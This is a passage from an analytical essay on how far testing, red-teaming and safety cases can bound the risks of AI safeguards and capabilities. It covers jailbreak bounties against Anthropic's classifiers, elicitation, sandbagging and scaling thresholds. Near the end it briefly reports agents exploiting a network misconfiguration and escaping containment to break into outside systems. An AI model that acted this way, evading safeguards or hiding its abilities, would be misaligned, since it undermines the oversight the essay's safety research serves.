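Littlewood and Wright instead count every demand and every failure since testing began. To reach the same confidence, software with one failure needs 6,635 demands in total, and software with two needs 8,402. A failure on demand 1,000 requires another 5,635 demands without a failure. Under this rule, if the first failure comes near the end of the first test, the second test is shorter than the first. They prefer a rule based on prediction, under which the software passes once it has about a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. The first test is the same length under both rules, but with the prediction rule the next test is longer after any failure.

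| First failure on demand | Further clean demands, first rule | Further clean demands, prediction rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Neither rule counts the repair as an improvement, because nobody knows how many future failures the fault would have caused. Both also leave out the possibility that the repair added a worse fault, so even these rules are not fully conservative.

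A company faces the same question after it blocks all twelve ways its contractors found to get malware from its model. If it repeats the exercise until the contractors find nothing, it will probably get a clean report eventually, even if the safeguards are still flawed. Readers of that report would need to know how many earlier rounds there were and what the contractors found in them.

### Evidence from design and process

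Since testing couldn't support the strictest claims, engineers looked for other evidence, such as the past success of the method used to build the software. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this adds little. If a method has worked on all n earlier projects, the chance that it works on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no other information. Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far short of the confidence needed for a standard of one failure in a billion hours.

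A mathematical proof can do better than testing, but it may contain an error. It also applies to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. NASA still recommended formal methods for life-critical systems because testing could not measure the reliability those systems needed.

Engineers also tried having several teams write the same program and using the majority's output. If three versions each failed independently once in 10,000 hours, two of them would fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. An input that makes one team's program fail is more likely than average to be difficult, so it is also more likely to make another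 team's program fail.

This matters for AI developers, who often rely on layers of safeguards. Suppose two filters each miss one attack in 1,000. If the misses are independent, one attack in a million gets past both. But suppose 1% of attacks are hard, and each filter independently misses a tenth of those and catches everything else. Each filter still misses one attack in 1,000, but one in 10,000 now gets past both, a hundred times as many as before. Filters built from similar language models may well share their hard cases.

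Aviation regulators did not set a number for software errors because they concluded that no available method gave trustworthy enough estimates. Their guidelines prescribed good development practice instead. British nuclear guidelines assumed that safety-critical software would never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so the plant's designers had to add separate safety systems to avoid relying on the software for anything better. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends planning for this from the beginning by keeping the number of interacting parts small enough for engineers to analyse.

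In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that they thought their earlier message was still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that marked the results was correct. They also found little hard evidence that the recommended practices worked. Language models are a harder case than any of these systems, because nobody writes their behaviour line by line and there is no exact specification of a harmful answer, which a proof would need.

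### Counting what turned up only once

*Fuzzing* means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. *STADS* (2018), by the computer scientist Marcel Böhme, treats fuzzing like a survey of species. A tester wants to know how likely the next input is to reveal something new, just as an ecologist who has caught 10,000 insects wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a new species.

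The Good-Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, approximates the chance that the next test of software or an AI safeguard will reveal a new flaw. It divides the number of flaws seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests have revealed 12 flaws exactly once each, and others more often, the chance is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%. This works because each of the 10,000 tests was equally likely to have come last. The last test would have revealed a new flaw only if no other test had found the same flaw, and that is true of 12 of the tests.

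The algebra is short. Let p_i be the chance that a test reveals flaw i, and assume that a test reveals at most one flaw. The chance that the next test reveals a flaw not seen in n tests is, on average,

U(n) = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)^n

The expected number of flaws seen exactly once in n tests is

F(n) = Σ n p_i (1 − p_i)^(n−1)

Dividing F(n) by n gives U(n − 1), which nearly equals U(n) when n is large. The tester doesn't need to know how many flaws exist or how rare they are.

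But if the tests have found no flaws, the estimate is zero, whether there were ten tests or ten million. Böhme avoids this by counting the different paths that inputs take through the program, since there are plenty of those even when nothing has crashed. On the assumption that a new vulnerability lies on a new path, the chance of finding a new path is an upper bound on the chance of finding a new vulnerability. (An unusual value could also cause a crash on a path that the fuzzer has already tried, and the bound would not cover that.)

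In Böhme's example, after 12 hours each input had a seven-in-a-million chance of revealing a new path, and the fuzzer was finding one every minute and a half. The tester could expect the wait to grow to 15 minutes by the 24th hour. She could then decide whether the remaining risk justified the cost of continuing. The hacking test's list of best scores doesn't contain enough information for that decision.

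### Why later flaws cost more

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran two fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time, to measure how the work needed to find bugs grows. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in about half the time, but each additional new bug takes exponentially more work. Reid (2020), in notes on *Fuzzing*, repeats their comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to find and each new one is harder.

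A simple model gives this result. Suppose a program has five flaws that each appear about once in 100 tests, five that appear once in 1,000, five once in 10,000, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing then finds about five more flaws. The invented hacking test follows the same kind of curve, at seven points per doubling.

In this model, every tenfold increase in testing cuts the Good-Turing estimate to a tenth but still finds five more flaws, so a report showing only the falling estimate would look too encouraging. The estimate describes only the next test, and an attacker may run as many tests as the developer did, or more. The developer could notice the problem from the number of flaws seen exactly once, which would stay at about two throughout. The outlook was better in Böhme's example, where the expected rate of discovery fell tenfold while the testing time only doubled, which suggests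 that the fuzzer was running out of paths it could reach.

The estimate also assumes that every test comes from the same source. Modern fuzzers break this assumption because they keep inputs that reached new paths and create variations of them. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the residual risk for such fuzzers. Methods that correct for this give more realistic estimates. *Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) gives a way to calculate in advance how many random tests to run before further gains in coverage become negligible, using only the number of statements or branches to cover. This bound is close to the modulus of convergence that AI evaluators lack, but it doesn't apply to fuzzers that learn from feedback.

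Researchers have also begun to check the estimators. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes running them on artificial programs whose reachable code is known, much as Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models to test elicitation. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) extrapolates from the largest difference seen in a program's resource use between runs. Jones and colleagues applied the same theory to harmful prompts.

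In 2026, *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* separated the error caused by too few fuzzing runs from the bias caused by where the runs start and how short they are. More runs reduce only that error. In one case, the estimated chance that a step triggers a bug dropped from 39% to 5% during the campaign, so an average over the whole campaign would not have been accurate for its beginning or its end.

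### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

AI developers have run searches of this kind on their safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its protections, and a *universal jailbreak* works reliably across many harmful questions. Anthropic trained language models called Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. They monitor users' prompts and the main model's answers, and block a narrow range of harmful content (Sharma et al., *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025).

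Anthropic first offered rewards of up to $15,000 to invited participants who could get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. It then ran a public demonstration for a week in February 2025, with eight questions arranged as levels.

| Test | Participants | Estimated hours | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed bug bounty | 183 | over 3,000 | no universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration | 339 | about 3,700 | four people passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |

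Littlewood and Strigini's formula suggests that Anthropic should not have been very surprised when its second test found a universal jailbreak. After 3,000 hours without one, the chance of another 3,700 is 3,000/6,700, or 45%, so the second test was slightly more likely than not to find one, even if nothing had changed between the tests.

However, the classifiers in the bug bounty refused too many harmless questions to be practical, and the public demonstration used a version that refused far fewer. By Littlewood and Wright's reasoning, the old version's clean record should not be credited to the new one. These two results alone cannot show whether the new version was weaker, the new participants were better or the first group was unlucky.

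When Anthropic introduced the classifiers with Claude Opus 4, it argued in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that they make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, and that the company can detect and repair the ones people do find. It did not claim that there were no jailbreaks. A further bug bounty and other red-teaming had revealed a small number of potentially effective ones, for which Anthropic had identified repairs.

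In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* described an improved version of its classifiers that uses less compute. Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts, finding one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. Because that vulnerability was seen only once, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt finds a new one is about one in 200,000. At that rate, a million further attempts would find at most about five more serious vulnerabilities, though an estimate based on a single flaw could easily be several times too low or too high.

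### From random inputs to attackers

That calculation assumes that the next million attempts will resemble the first 198,000. But an attacker who finds a weak point tries variations on it, tells others about it and drops the approaches that failed. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that the residual risk estimate for software covers only an attacker with similar or fewer resources than the tester and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. For AI safeguards, the same limit excludes attackers who think of a better method than the testers used.

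Adaptive testing finds more flaws, but its results are harder to interpret. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming program that chooses each test based on earlier results. The program found more failures than a fixed set of prompts on every model for which the paper compares the two. The paper warns that because the program concentrates on known weaknesses, its failure rates don't estimate how common failures are in use.

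A developer can reduce the problem by counting people or teams instead of prompts, because people working separately are closer to independent trials. None of the 183 participants in the bug bounty found a universal jailbreak. By the zero-success rule, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1.6% of similar people would find one with similar effort. This bound is weaker than one based on hours or prompts, but much easier to defend. It still allows up to 16 successes among 1,000 such attackers, and one success may be enough to defeat the safeguard if the finder publishes it.

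Repeated discoveries also help estimate how many flaws remain. If three or four contractors independently found each of the twelve malware holes, there are probably few others that contractors of that kind would find, but if only one contractor found each hole, there are probably many more. A company that blocks each hole as soon as someone reports it loses this evidence, because nobody else can discover the same hole. To keep the evidence, it could leave one group of testers on the unpatched version, or replay later attempts against that version to see which old holes they would have used.

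These estimates don't cover attacks that no tester has thought of. Ecologists who trap insects only at ground level can estimate how many species they have missed there, but not how many live in the treetops. In February 2026 AISI published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which describes a fully automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. No one could have predicted the attack's success rate from thousands of hours of human red-teaming, because no human tester was working that way.

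### Measuring the effort to break a safeguard

A search that finds no flaws could have lasted an afternoon or a year, so a developer might report how much effort a successful attack took. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) does this. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would have been the same for all of them. But the expert time needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

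These times let evaluators compare models and detect improvement. They also make it harder for a developer to hide a weak search, because readers can tell a 3,000-hour search from a 30-hour one. But a successful attack in 7 hours shows only that 7 hours can be enough. A safety claim needs a lower bound on the effort, such as "nobody can do this in under 7 hours", and a faster attacker could later refute that. The fastest break time is another best-so-far record, which later attempts can only lower.

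Luck also strongly affects such figures. Suppose that each of AISI's times is for a single success, and that an expert has the same chance of success every hour. A break after 7 hours then gives a 95% confidence interval for the average time of about 2 to 277 hours. If the two models were equally hard to break, one time would still be at least 42 times the other in about 5% of cases. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. If experts start with the attacks most likely to work, their times would vary less than this calculation assumes.

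Several teams working separately for a fixed time would give a better measure. If 29 teams each spent 100 hours on a safeguard and all failed, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of similar teams would break it in 100 hours. This would take 2,900 hours in total, about as many as the bug bounty. But the average bounty participant spent only about 16 hours, so the bounty's result provides little evidence about someone willing to spend 100. If some teams succeed, the developer should also report those that failed, because averaging only the successes would make the safeguard look easier to break than it is.

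Hours of human work are becoming a poor measure of an attack's difficulty as attackers automate. AISI's automated attack needs little expert time once someone has built it, but it makes very many attempts, and the classifiers flag many of them. Evaluators could therefore also report the money spent, the number of queries, and how many of those queries a monitoring system would have flagged before the first success. An attack that takes minutes of expert time but sets off thousands of warnings may be less dangerous than one that takes a week and sets off none.

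How long a jailbreak stays usable matters as much as how long it takes to find. Anthropic aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. At the public demonstration's pace of one universal jailbreak a week, a working jailbreak would exist about half the time if repairs took a week and about an eighth of the time if they took a day. Both figures assume Anthropic learns of each jailbreak immediately. A participant in a demonstration has a reason to report a success, but an attacker who wants to use a jailbreak will keep it secret, so Anthropic has to find it through monitoring.

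## A safety case built on a model's inability to mount cyber-attacks

A developer doesn't need to defend its safeguards if it can show that the model is too weak to do serious harm without them. Safety researchers call this an *inability argument*. The alternatives are a *control argument*, in which safeguards stop a capable model from causing harm, and a *trustworthiness argument*, in which a capable model reliably behaves well. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyber-attacks, because developers were already relying on such arguments without spelling out the steps. The slightly earlier *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument, only as an illustration, by listing capability "red lines" and evidence that the model hasn't crossed them.

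### From cyber risk to a test score

The top claim in the template is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It includes no numerical risk threshold because Goemans and colleagues thought nobody could yet evaluate one reliably. They break the claim into narrower ones until a test result can support each of them.

The safety case first splits attacks into known and new kinds. For known kinds, the developer claims that the model would give attackers no uplift in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Uplift here means raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled class. Nobody can list new kinds of attack in advance, so for those the developer relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

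The developer then divides known attacks into *risk models*, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure and exploits them. Goemans and colleagues start with the least demanding attacks, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that attacks that are harder for people are also harder for models.

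For this risk model, the developer tests the model on *proxy tasks*, which stand in for the real attack. These are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The threshold is the performance of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Experts, or trials with people at both skill levels, must confirm that the tasks and the threshold reflect real attacks. One recorded doubt is that commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks the model fails. Finally, evaluators run the tests and report a score below the threshold.

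At each level, the developer also has to claim that the breakdown is adequate, for example that the chosen risk models cover the attacks that matter. The split into known and new attacks is adequate by definition, since every attack is one or the other. For the other breakdowns, the developer has to give evidence that they are adequate or assume it.

### How a score becomes a ceiling

Suppose the developer with the 100 hacking tasks uses this template, and an apprentice would solve 50% of them. The model solved 31% with 8 million tokens per attempt. The developer needs to show that the non-expert could solve at most 50% with the model's help, but the test shows only that the model can solve at least 31%.

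The template connects the two with claim C7.x, that there was no underelicitation. This means the attacker can't get a higher score than the testers did, so A is at most 31%. C7.x is the only step that turns the score from a lower bound into an upper bound. The other steps extend that upper bound from the tasks to the risk model, and from the risk model to cyber risk in general.

C7.x doesn't require testers to find the model's true limit, because Goemans and colleagues define ordinary underelicitation as getting less out of the model than the attacker in the risk model foreseeably could. They assume that a non-expert attacker has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while the best-resourced states have up to $1 billion and several years.

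AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens always cost less than $60. At that rate, an attempt with 64 million tokens costs less than $77, so even with only $1,000 the non-expert can afford 13 attempts on one target. On the climbing curve, a single attempt of that size scores 52%. The developer's test at 8 million tokens therefore falls well short of the template's standard.

For the most skilled attackers, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to keep improving the prompts, the training and the scaffold until they see no spurious failures and the gains diminish. But gains can diminish before the model reaches its best possible performance. Ideally, evaluators would also continue until no known approach would predictably bring a large improvement. This rule is better because a reviewer can check which known approaches were tried. It still misses approaches that attackers keep to themselves,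 and a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on. The template addresses both problems with a conservative threshold, but it gives no way to work out how conservative the threshold should be.

The model might also hold back deliberately. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024, and proposed fine-tuning as a way to gather evidence against it. They also noted that fine-tuning on poor examples might fail to reveal a hidden ability. Later experiments support this concern. In them, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the performance hidden by one kind of lock.

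### A tester in place of the attacker

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an article from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a way to support the weak step without finding the model's limit. The developer has a tester who is at least as capable as the untrusted user try to get the model over the threshold. If the tester has the same tools and at least as much time and money as the user, and still fails, the user would probably fail too.

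This means the developer has to compare the testers with the attackers by their skills, hours and spending, instead of measuring the distance between a score and an unknown limit, which nobody can do. The comparison also gives the developer a reason to stop testing once the testers have done more than the attackers could.

Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors as testers, who outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and are probably more skilled. The number of testers matters as well as their skill. Suppose each person who works on a model has a 1% chance of thinking of a certain trick. One expert will almost certainly miss it, 100 contractors have a 63% chance of finding it, and 1,000 attackers are nearly certain to find it. The testers therefore have to match the attackers as a group. Terrorists are easier to match than criminals who want to break into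 companies, because there are many more such criminals. Contractors with similar training may also miss the same tricks, just as independently written programs fail on the same inputs.

Testers can make up for smaller numbers with better access to the model. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest that evaluators may need a version without safety training, and permission to fine-tune it, while customers get only monitored access. They think these advantages may let a developer justify the assumption of adequate elicitation for misuse by people. They don't see how anyone could justify it for a model that causes harm on its own initiative. Testers could not then be compared with a human attacker, so they would have to get close to the limit of what the model can do.

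Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and outside experts to review the justifications. They list three assumptions about existing models: that evaluators have considered every route to harm, that failure at the proxy tasks implies failure at the real ones, and that elicitation was adequate. Seven more concern forecasts about future models.

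Publishing an assumption gives reviewers something to check, though it doesn't make the assumption true. METR (2025) lists an intention to elicit models' full capabilities among the common elements of developers' safety policies. An outsider can do little to check an intention, but could much more easily challenge a statement that testers spent $1,000 per task and tried five named scaffolds.

Barnett and Thiergart would also let regulators halt development when the justifications are inadequate. They believe many of the assumptions can't currently be well justified, so a strict regulator could stop a lot of development. A less drastic option is to let developers narrow a claim until they can support it.

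### A claim with a budget and an expiry date

A narrower version of C7.x has the form "no attacker spending up to X with methods known by date D exceeds score Y". For the hacking test, it might be:

> Until 1 March 2027, nobody will be able to solve more than 50% of tasks like these by using this model through the developer's servers, spending up to $1,000 per target and relying on methods published by 1 December 2026.

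To test this, the developer tries the five most promising published methods on 100 tasks, spending up to $1,000 per task on each method, or at most $500,000 in total. The developer counts a task as solved if any method solves it, which allows the attacker up to $5,000 per target instead of the $1,000 they have. Suppose the model solves 34 tasks.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that supports it | What the evidence leaves open |
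| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to $1,000 per target | Test runs with the full budget | Lower token prices, which would buy more attempts |
| Methods published by 1 December | A dated list of methods and their results | Published methods and combinations that nobody tried |
| At most 50% | 34 of 100 randomly chosen tasks solved, so below 43% with 95% confidence | Whether seven points are enough for missed methods |
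| Through the developer's servers | Account controls and protection against theft of the model | A theft that nobody notices |
| Until 1 March | Monitoring and a plan for retesting | Methods that appear in the meantime |

The spending limit is the best-supported part of the claim, because testers can spend that much themselves. If token prices might halve by March, the developer should test in December with double the limit, $2,000 per task. The claim covers "published" methods rather than all "known" ones, because a developer can search the literature but not a criminal group's private notes. Private methods need a safety margin or a separate argument.

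The seven-point margin in this example is thin, since a better scaffold added 14 points in the original hacking test. With 400 tasks and the same 34% score, the upper bound would fall to about 38% and the margin would grow to 12 points, but the test would cost four times as much.

Cost limits which attackers a test can cover. In Goemans and colleagues' classification, a moderately resourced state spends $1 million to $10 million on an operation. If it spent $1 million of that on tokens for one target, a developer would have to spend $100 million per method to match it on 100 tasks. A developer is unlikely to pay that much, so the claim about such attackers has to rest on extrapolation or safeguards.

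Because conditions may change before the expiry date, the developer could also agree to reopen the claim if it trains the model further, if token prices halve, or if someone publishes a method that adds more than seven points for a similar model. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a similar policy at OpenAI, which reconsiders its reports on models at least every six months and revises them if further training or new integrations change a model's abilities or risks. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of use.

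### Methods nobody has invented yet

One objection is that someone will eventually find a better method than the testers had. Redwood Research accepts that a developer probably can't find a substitute for the whole machine-learning research community. A claim about the model's abilities as of December could still be true in June but useless by then.

For a model on the developer's own servers, though, the claim only has to hold until the next test. Redwood Research proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeating the evaluation as methods improve. Testers can use everything published since the last round, so they keep up with attackers who depend on published research. If the model's score has risen too far, the developer can restrict or withdraw it, which it couldn't do if the weights were public.

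Access limits also help because testers have fewer people to match if only vetted customers can use a model's strongest hacking abilities. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes such a scheme at OpenAI, which reserves some advanced cyber capabilities for vetted defenders and researchers. OpenAI also investigates misuse after it happens, when it can combine information from several accounts.

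Monitoring has to cover the gaps between tests. If the developer tests every three months and new methods appear at random times, a new method will be in use for an average of six weeks before the next test. Goemans and colleagues raise two doubts about monitoring, that harm may happen faster than the developer can respond and that the developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

An incident at OpenAI gives some idea of how long a response can take. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent in a training run exploited a network misconfiguration to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job kept running for roughly another two and a half hours. OpenAI's control system for research can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this shortens the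 delay only slightly if most of it was spent deciding whether to give the order. Misuse by customers may also be harder to recognise than an unexpected connection, because security professionals make many of the same requests as attackers.

The reply to the objection is reasonable for hosted models, but it changes the argument. An inability claim is supposed to hold even without safeguards, and monitoring, vetting and the power to withdraw a model are all safeguards. The developer then has an inability argument for known methods and a control argument for methods discovered later.

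### Recorded doubts and rough percentages

Safety engineers call a reason why a claim might fail a *defeater*. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies an established method, Assurance 2.0, to the cyber template. The developer records each defeater, tries to remove it by changing the system or the safety case, and must justify leaving any doubts that remain. For the claim about the hacking test, one entry might be "an attacker has an unpublished scaffold that adds more than seven points".

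Barrett and colleagues recommend ranking defeaters by how much they would reduce confidence, how badly they would damage the logic, how likely they are to hold and how much work they would take to resolve. They also want outsiders whose explicit goal is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

Barrett and colleagues distinguish how confident a decision-maker should be in the whole argument from any probability in the claim itself. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine are right 19 times out of 20, the 95% describes the forecaster's reliability. Adding a budget and a date makes a claim more modest, so a developer can often be more confident in it.

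Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a small fragment of the cyber safety case, with seven components that all had to hold, would require 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 0.993^7, or about 0.95. Adding up the seven doubts of 0.7% gives a total doubt of about 5%.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding up doubts |
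| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 90% | 48% | 30% |

Small differences in the inputs change the product a lot. An expert who says "about 95%" might as easily have said 90% or 99%, which would make the product 48% or 93%.

Multiplying also assumes that the components are independent. If all seven have a probability of 95% and fail only together, the overall probability is 95% rather than the 70% that multiplying gives. That could happen if one missed scaffold undermined several claims at once. Adding up the doubts doesn't require independence, because it gives the lowest overall probability consistent with those of the components.

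Treating linked claims as independent usually makes the result too pessimistic when all the claims have to hold, but it makes the result too optimistic when there are alternative arguments for the same claim. Barrett and colleagues suggest that several diverse arguments might raise confidence. If two independent arguments are each 90% likely to be sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. But if both assume adequate elicitation, and that assumption has an 8% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is sound can't exceed 92%.

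The result also depends on how the writer divides the argument, because leaving an assumption out of the calculation gives it a probability of 100%. In the template, Goemans and colleagues assume without evidence that ordinary underelicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways elicitation can fall short. An analyst who left out that assumption would be treating it as certain.

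A number for the elicitation claim is especially hard to justify. A developer could cite a record of similar claims that nobody later refuted, but by the zero-success rule it would need about 430 of them to support a figure of 99.3% with 95% confidence. Barrett and colleagues instead tried having language models play a panel of experts who estimate probabilities. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but the models may repeat the same mistake. The researchers found it hard to get credible numbers, though producing them can improve the safety case. Rough probabilities are probably good enough for deciding which doubt to investigate next, but they are a poor basis for releasing a model at a total of 95% that would be held back at 90%.

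### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company protects its models from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before staff can use the model in their ordinary work and another before release. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

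The protections OpenAI describes belong mostly to control and trustworthiness arguments. During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring. For staff use and public release, it relies more on the model's alignment and on classifiers that block dangerous requests. Anthropic also argued from safeguards in its 2025 report on its protections for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI can no longer argue that its strongest models are unable to mount cyber-attacks, because its *Path to Astra* concluded in September that Astra had reached the company's highest level of cyber capability.

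Testing such models thoroughly is dangerous. In July 2026, during an internal cyber evaluation, OpenAI's models got around their containment and broke into systems belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. A convincing inability argument requires evaluators to give a model better tools and larger budgets, so they also need stronger containment.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. A control argument also contains a step like C7.x, the claim that red teams tried at least as hard to break the safeguards as attackers will. The assessors could challenge that claim by comparing the red teams' hours, budgets and methods with those of the attackers in OpenAI's risk models.

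## Thresholds that can no longer be ruled out at Anthropic and OpenAI

A developer has to judge how dangerous a model might be before choosing safeguards for it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that based this judgement on capability thresholds. If a model could, for example, help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it more strictly. The company has since revised the policy eight times, and several revisions deal with models that it could not show to be either above or below a threshold.

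### A buffer measured in computing power

The 2023 policy called for tests with a sixfold *scaling buffer*, a safety margin measured in *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms). If a model trained with effective compute C passed, Anthropic intended the result to cover models trained with up to 6C. It had to test again by 4C, so that training could continue up to 6C while the evaluators finished their work.

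How long a buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer lasts almost ten months, and evaluators have about two months between the fourfold and sixfold marks. If the pace doubled, to 81-fold a year, the buffer would last five months and evaluators would have one month between those marks.

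To apply a buffer, evaluators need to know which score marks its edge. Anthropic called this score a *yellow line*. Once a model passes it, the company can no longer rule out that the model has reached the real threshold, the *red line*, though it may still be well short.

Suppose the red line on the hacking test is 50%, and each doubling of effective compute adds 5 points. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings, or 13 points, which puts the yellow line at 37%, so the model that scored 31% passes. If each doubling adds 10 points instead, the yellow line is at 24% and the same model fails. Setting the line therefore requires predicting how quickly ability rises with scale, much as turning a best score into an upper bound requires a modulus of convergence.

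In an October 2024 entry in its policy log (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year and admitted that its techniques couldn't predict the buffer with confidence. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish the buffer and had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, which alone can raise a score a great deal.

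Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. That was plausible for 2024 models, but the judgement was itself an informal estimate of how much the tests had missed.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy dropped the earlier sixfold buffer and the rule that evaluators should use 1% of compute on elicitation. Evaluators now had to match the effort expected from real adversaries and informally estimate what further scaling would add. Instead of relying on tests specified in advance, Anthropic required a positive case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. The policy did not specify how large that margin had to be.

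### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter standard aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold for these protections. But its policy also required them for any model it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and it could not show this for Claude Opus 4.

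Under Anthropic's rule, the developer with the 31% score adds the safeguards because nobody has shown that the model can't cross 50%. If the rule required proof of danger, the developer would add nothing, since no run has crossed that threshold. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to add protection, as it is in the statistical test for an absent capability.

The safeguards had drawbacks even if Opus 4 was harmless. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers sometimes blocked legitimate questions. In the company's 2025 paper on them, an updated version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic also protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

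These costs are modest compared with the harm the safeguards might prevent. Suppose the safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model were past the threshold. They are worth adding if the chance that it is past the threshold is above 0.1%. But withholding the model, at a cost of $500 million, would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 50%. Precaution was easy to defend for Opus 4 because Anthropic could still sell the model.

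Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In practice, further testing is more likely to make a model look more dangerous than less dangerous, and stronger models soon follow. By July 2026, the policy included a plan to maintain or improve these protections.

### OpenAI's precautionary High ratings

OpenAI has followed the same approach. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer, as High for biology, although according to the system card it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model,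 as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

A developer that rates a model High as a precaution doesn't have to prove that the model is below High, but it must still argue that the model is below Critical. Anthropic had the same problem in 2025, when it had to rule out that Opus 4 needed protections stronger than Level 3. Not knowing a model's maximum capability matters again at the next threshold, where the safeguards cost more and a false alarm does more damage. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest level of cyber capability about seven months after it first applied the High rating for cybersecurity as a precaution.

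### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, as well as trigger its own safeguards. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. Anthropic could apply its own safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, but that uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking others to accept the same burdens.

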